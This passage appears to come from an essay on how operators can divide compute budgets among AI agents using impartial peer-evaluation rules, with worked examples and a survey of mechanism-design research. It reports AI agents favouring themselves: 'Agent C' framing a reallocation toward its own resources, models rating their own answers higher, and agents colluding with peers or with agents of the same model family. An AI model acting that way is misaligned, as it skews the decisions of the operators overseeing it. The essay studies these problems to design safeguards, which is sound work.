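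The operator should try the new session filters and edge caps on later trades before relying on them. Agent C presumably chose them after looking at the same 382 trades, and anyone who divides that many trades into enough groups will find some that lost money by chance.

The operator should set the reallocation aside until there is a shutdown, when someone other than Agent C can decide. The essay doesn't say whether the real operator did this. Agent C could then submit its costs and results on the same form as every other function, for someone else to score. It could no longer frame the choice, but the operator would still get the facts that only Agent C was likely to know.

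## Allocation rules that ignore an agent's opinion of itself

An outside allocator has to know enough about the work to compare the functions. In some systems nobody outside the pool knows that much, such as when agents have spent months on a technical project and only they have read each other's output. The agents then have to judge one another while competing for the same budget. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem among people, usually with prizes, grants or shared profits at stake. They have designed rules under which an agent's report can't change what that agent receives.

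### What makes a rule impartial

Agents that are forbidden to rate themselves can still increase their own share by underrating others. Suppose four agents score each other out of ten, and the operator divides the budget in proportion to the points each one receives. If every score is 8, each agent has 24 points and gets 25% of the budget. If one agent instead gives the others zero, it keeps its 24 points while each of the others drops to 16, and its share rises to 33%.

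An impartial rule prevents this. Let *r*ᵢ be agent *i*'s report, *r*₋ᵢ the reports of all the other agents, and *f*ᵢ the share that the rule gives to agent *i*. The rule is impartial if, for every agent *i* and any two reports *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ′ that it could make,

*f*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) = *f*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ′, *r*₋ᵢ).

An operator can check whether a rule ignores an agent's opinion of itself by examining the rule, without knowing why the agent might favour itself. Computer scientists often call such a rule "strategyproof", on the assumption that agents care only about their own share.

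The simplest impartial rule puts each of *n* agents in charge of 1/*n* of the budget, which it must divide among the others. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, call it "Dividing a Dollar". Suppose a trader, an analyst, a librarian and a writer all agree that the right shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Each divides its quarter of the budget among the other three in those proportions:

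| Who divides the quarter | Trader | Analyst | Librarian | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | – | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Analyst | 18.75 | – | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Librarian | 16.67 | 5.56 | – | 2.78 |
| Writer | 16.67 | 5.56 | 2.78 | – |
| **Total, %** | **52.1** | **23.6** | **12.2** | **12.2** |

All four agents are honest and agree with each other, yet the trader gets eight percentage points less than they all think it should because it has to give its own quarter away. The error shrinks in a larger pool. If one of 12 agents deserves 60% and the other 11 deserve equal shares of the rest, the first agent gets 57.1%.

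### Carrying out a unanimous opinion

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, found a way to remove this error for four or more participants. Each participant reports only how the others compare, for example that the trader deserves three times as much as the librarian. The paper calls a rule consensual if it carries out any division that agrees with every report, and exact if it always distributes the whole budget.

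Their method also splits the budget into *n* equal parts, but uses them differently. Each part has a different "residual" agent, whose report the rule ignores for that part. Every other agent *i* receives this fraction of the part:

1 / (1 + the sum, over every other agent *j*, of the reported ratio of *j*'s share to *i*'s share).

This formula does not use agent *i*'s own report. If several agents report the same ratio, the rule averages their figures. The residual agent gets whatever is left.

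Take the part for which the writer is the residual agent. The reports put the analyst's share at a third of the trader's, and the librarian's and writer's at a sixth each. The other three agents therefore receive:

- Trader: 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 60%
- Analyst: 1 / (1 + 3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 20%
- Librarian: 1 / (1 + 6 + 2 + 1) = 10%

The writer gets the remaining 10%. The other three parts come out the same way, so the whole budget follows the unanimous opinion. The rule is still impartial because the writer's report doesn't count for this part, so it can't increase its own remainder, and the other three can't change their own fractions.

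The theorem shows that, for four or more participants who each think all the others deserve something, the rule is exact, impartial and consensual, treats all participants alike, and never jumps when a report changes slightly. The one condition on the averaging method is that the average of any set of ratios, multiplied by the average of their inverses, must be at least 1. Otherwise the fractions could add up to more than the whole. The ordinary average meets this condition, but the harmonic mean does not.

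If the agents' reports nearly agree on a division, the method produces one close to it. It also works when some agents can't judge some of the others, as long as at least two other agents can compare each pair.

Three participants are too few, because only one of them can compare any given pair. Suppose the trader reports that the analyst deserves three times as much as the librarian, the analyst reports that the librarian deserves three times as much as the trader, and the librarian reports that the trader deserves three times as much as the analyst. The three reports contradict each other, but any two of them are compatible, and the third agent could have submitted a report that agreed with both. A consensual rule would then have had to carry out the division all three agreed on. A rule that is also impartial must give that agent the same share whatever it reports, so the other two reports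 completely determine its share.

Here each agent's share is 1 / (1 + 3 + 1/3), or 23.1%, so the rule distributes only 69.2% of the budget. De Clippel and colleagues prove that this is the only impartial and consensual rule for three participants, and that it distributes the whole budget only when the reports are consistent. The leftover matters more to business partners dividing a profit than to an operator, who can keep unspent tokens for later.

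### Choosing winners instead of dividing a budget

Some resources can't be divided. An operator may have to decide which four of 12 agents keep running, or which one gets authority over the rest. If the agents vote, each can improve its own chances by withholding its vote from a close rival.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies rules that choose exactly *k* of *n* agents. Each agent may approve any number of the others, and the aim is to choose the *k* agents with the most approvals in total. Its first theorem is that no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest possible total when *k* is at least 1 and less than *n*.

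An example with two agents and one place shows why. Suppose the trader and the analyst approve of each other, and the rule picks the trader. If the analyst withdraws its approval, an impartial rule can't respond by picking the analyst, so it must still pick the trader, even though the analyst now has the only approval.

Assigning agents to groups at random avoids this result. The rule, called a random partition, chooses about the same number of agents from each group, counting only approvals from the other groups. An agent's approvals can therefore affect who is chosen from other groups, but not whether it is chosen itself. Alon and colleagues prove that the rule is impartial for any number of groups. With two groups, the chosen agents have on average at least a quarter as many approvals as the best possible choice. If the number of groups is about the cube root of *k*, this fraction approaches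 100% as *k* grows.

For a single place, they proved that no impartial rule can guarantee a winner who has, on average, more than half as many nominations as the most nominated agent. They conjectured that some rule guarantees half, and Fischer and Klimm (2013) found one in *Optimal Impartial Selection*.

A random partition can exclude good agents even when every vote is accurate. Suppose an operator assigns each of 12 agents to one of two groups by coin toss, then keeps the top two from each group. The four best agents will split evenly between the groups only three times in eight. On average, about 0.75 of the four will lose their place because more than two of them landed in the same group.

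Aziz and colleagues reduce this loss by letting the number of winners vary between groups. Each agent divides one point among some agents outside its group, and each group earns places in proportion to the points it receives. In their worked example, eight agents in four groups compete for five places. The groups earn 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 places, so one group gets two places and the others get one each. A lottery decides which group gets two, with odds set so that each group's expected number of places matches what it earned. The rule is impartial because the points an agent gives can't change what its own group earns or how the group's members rank. In the paper's simulations, the rule picked high-quality agents more often than earlier impartial rules did.

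In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013), Holzman and Moulin study a single prize for which every agent must nominate exactly one other. They prove that no impartial rule, even one that uses a lottery, can guarantee both that an agent nominated by everyone else wins and that the winner has at least one nomination. They also prove that a rule without a lottery can't be impartial if it depends only on how many nominations each agent receives, unless it always picks the same winner. An operator who wants an impartial vote therefore has to record who nominated whom.

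Holzman and Moulin also offer a workable rule for seven or more agents. The rule divides the agents into two or more districts, with at least four agents in one and three in each of the others. An agent becomes a local winner if a majority of its own district nominates it. The nominations of all the other agents then decide between the local winners. If no district has a local winner, the prize goes to a default agent chosen in advance, who may have no nominations. Holzman and Moulin expect this to be rare when there are many districts and agents tend to nominate others from their own.

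An operator can often avoid these problems by not requiring exactly one winner. In *Impartial nomination correspondences*, Tamura and Ohseto (2014) show that the two guarantees become compatible with impartiality if the rule can name several winners. Suppose the trader leads the analyst by one nomination, and the analyst nominated the trader. The analyst could have drawn level by nominating someone else. Their rule removes that incentive by letting the analyst win as well. Leaving the prize unawarded can also help, according to Olckers and Walsh's (2024) survey of this research, *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*. An operator can do this by keeping the tokens.

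### How people behave when they judge their competitors

In 2009, the astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed that applicants for telescope time should rank some of each other's proposals. Applicants whose rankings matched the consensus would see their own proposals move up slightly, to discourage them from marking down rivals. The rule is not impartial, because an applicant's rankings affect where their own proposal places. Olckers and Walsh classify it as a reward for agreeing with others.

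The US National Science Foundation tried a similar scheme in its 2013 pilot. Aziz and colleagues say that applicants reviewed each other's proposals and earned bonus points for agreeing with the consensus ranking. They object that the bonus encourages reviewers to guess what others will think instead of giving their own opinion. But they note that removing it might be worse, since reviewers could then help themselves by marking others down.

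Several observatories now use applicants as reviewers. The Gemini Observatory has done so in its fast-turnaround programme since 2015, and ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has done so for most proposals since 2021. Wolfgang Kerzendorf and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in a trial at the European Southern Observatory, review by applicants gave statistically the same results as a traditional expert panel. This is good evidence that competitors can judge each other's work competently, but weaker evidence that they do so honestly, because a few applicants who marked down their closest rivals would hardly change the overall agreement.

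Other studies have found that people manipulate such schemes. Olckers and Walsh cite research in which employees competing for a promotion gave their coworkers lower grades, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured friends and family. In laboratory experiments, people who made art or labelled envelopes for a prize also sabotaged their competitors. An impartial rule removes the incentive to sabotage competitors but not the incentive to favour friends. Most of the theory leaves out favouritism because it assumes that participants care only about their own chances.

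Rewarding agreement would be a particularly poor choice for language models, because it would penalise an agent that noticed a mistake the others share.

### Twelve models that grade each other

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 AI models from nine companies assess each other. Each model wrote 35 questions, 420 in total, on topics from logic puzzles to current events. Every model answered all the questions and then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The final ranking used only the 55,440 scores that models gave to other models' answers, with names hidden and answers in random order.

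Most of the models gave their own answers higher scores than the other 11 models did, although several were close to neutral or harsher on themselves. Margalit and colleagues warn that this gap does not measure self-preference alone, because it also depends on how strict a model is in general, so a model that scores all answers generously will appear to favour itself.

The researchers checked the scores by repeating the exercise on questions with known answers. On 264 questions about common misconceptions, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with its peers' scores for it, but only 0.54 with its scores for itself. On 611 maths problems, the correlation between accuracy and peer scores was 0.87. Leaving out self-ratings therefore loses little when the other agents can judge the work.

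Peers were less reliable on the models' own questions, many of which had no single right answer. One researcher scored a sample of the answers to these questions by hand, and the correlation with the peer scores was 0.52. An operator dividing a budget between analysis and trading also faces a question with no single right answer.

The models also wrote the questions they were judged on, which could have given them an advantage. The average advantage was only 0.04 points. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions than on other models' questions, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower.

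The ranking is not impartial, as Margalit and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can still improve its position by marking down a rival. Each model's final score is an average from 11 judges. If one judge lowered all its scores for a rival from 9 to 1, the rival's average would drop by about 0.73 points, which could easily reverse a close result. Nobody gave the models a reason to do this, since no budget or position depended on the ranking. Operators therefore can't learn from the study whether agents would sabotage each other for resources, or whether an impartial rule would stop them.

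It also doesn't report whether models favoured others from the same company, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had two models in the group. The raw scores are public, so someone could test this by comparing the scores each of these models received from its company's other model with those it received from other companies' models.

### Poor judgement, indirect benefits and collusion

An impartial rule stops an agent from changing its own share, but doesn't improve its judgement of others. If all the agents overrate polished writing, the writing agent will get too many tokens. The rule also discards what an agent knows about its own needs. An operator can recover some of this knowledge by letting agents return tokens they can't use, since an agent has nothing to gain by returning tokens it needs.

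The rule also can't stop an agent from benefiting through someone else's share. In the four-agent example, if the analyst gives its whole quarter of the budget to the librarian, the librarian's share rises from 12.2% to 34.0%. The analyst's own share stays at 23.6%, but if it makes 60% of the requests to the knowledge base, as in the stake table, it gains the equivalent of about 13% of the budget. The rule by de Clippel and colleagues, used with ordinary averages, doesn't prevent this either. If the analyst reports that the librarian deserves almost everything, the librarian's share rises from 10% to about 34%. An impartial rule would therefore have blocked Agent C's first option, tokens for its own sessions, but not its second, the knowledge base.

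Two agents can also collude by favouring each other. If the analyst and the writer give each other their whole quarters under the simplest rule, their combined share rises from 36% to 77%. Carvalho and Larson (2013) note in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* that their own impartial sharing rule has the same weakness. They also propose a method that resists collusion, in which each agent predicts how the others will evaluate a particular agent.

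Alon and colleagues prove that a rule for choosing winners can guarantee little more than a random draw if it must prevent collusion, meaning that no group of agents can all gain by misreporting together. When choosing *k* of *n* agents, such a rule can guarantee at most *k*/(*n* − 1) of the best possible total of approvals, while a random draw guarantees *k*/*n*. For three winners among 12 agents, these fractions are 27% and 25%. The limit applies even if the rule only has to prevent collusion between pairs.

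### Treating a model family as one participant

Agents that run on the same model could favour each other without coordinating, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it endorsed its successor far more often than an outside model. An operator can guard against this by treating each family of models as one participant, so that agents judge only agents from other families.

Suppose eight equally deserving agents belong to four families of two. Under the simplest rule, each agent divides 12.5% of the budget among the other seven. If the two agents in one family give their full shares to each other while the other six divide theirs equally, that family gets 46.4% of the budget instead of 25%. If each agent may give only to other families, the same family gets 25% however its members divide their shares.

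This protection leaves the operator with less information. With 12 agents in two equal families, excluding an agent's own family reduces the number of agents judging it from 11 to six. If their errors are independent and typically about 10 points, the typical error of the average rises from 3.0 to 4.1 points. The excluded agents may also be the ones that know its work best.

Families of unequal size cause a further problem. If six of eight agents run on the same model and each agent still controls an eighth of the budget, the large family can get at most the quarter controlled by the other two agents, however good its work is. If those two belong to separate families, giving each family control of an equal share of the budget would raise that limit to two-thirds.

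The number of participants also falls, and the theorem by de Clippel and colleagues then applies to families instead of agents. An operator with 12 agents on three models has only three participants, too few for a rule that is impartial, exact and consensual. With two families, an impartial rule that distributes the whole budget can't use the reports. Neither family's report can affect its own share, so it can't affect the other family's share either, because that is the remainder. An operator whose four agents run on two models would have to fix the split between the models in advance or find someone outside both families to decide it.
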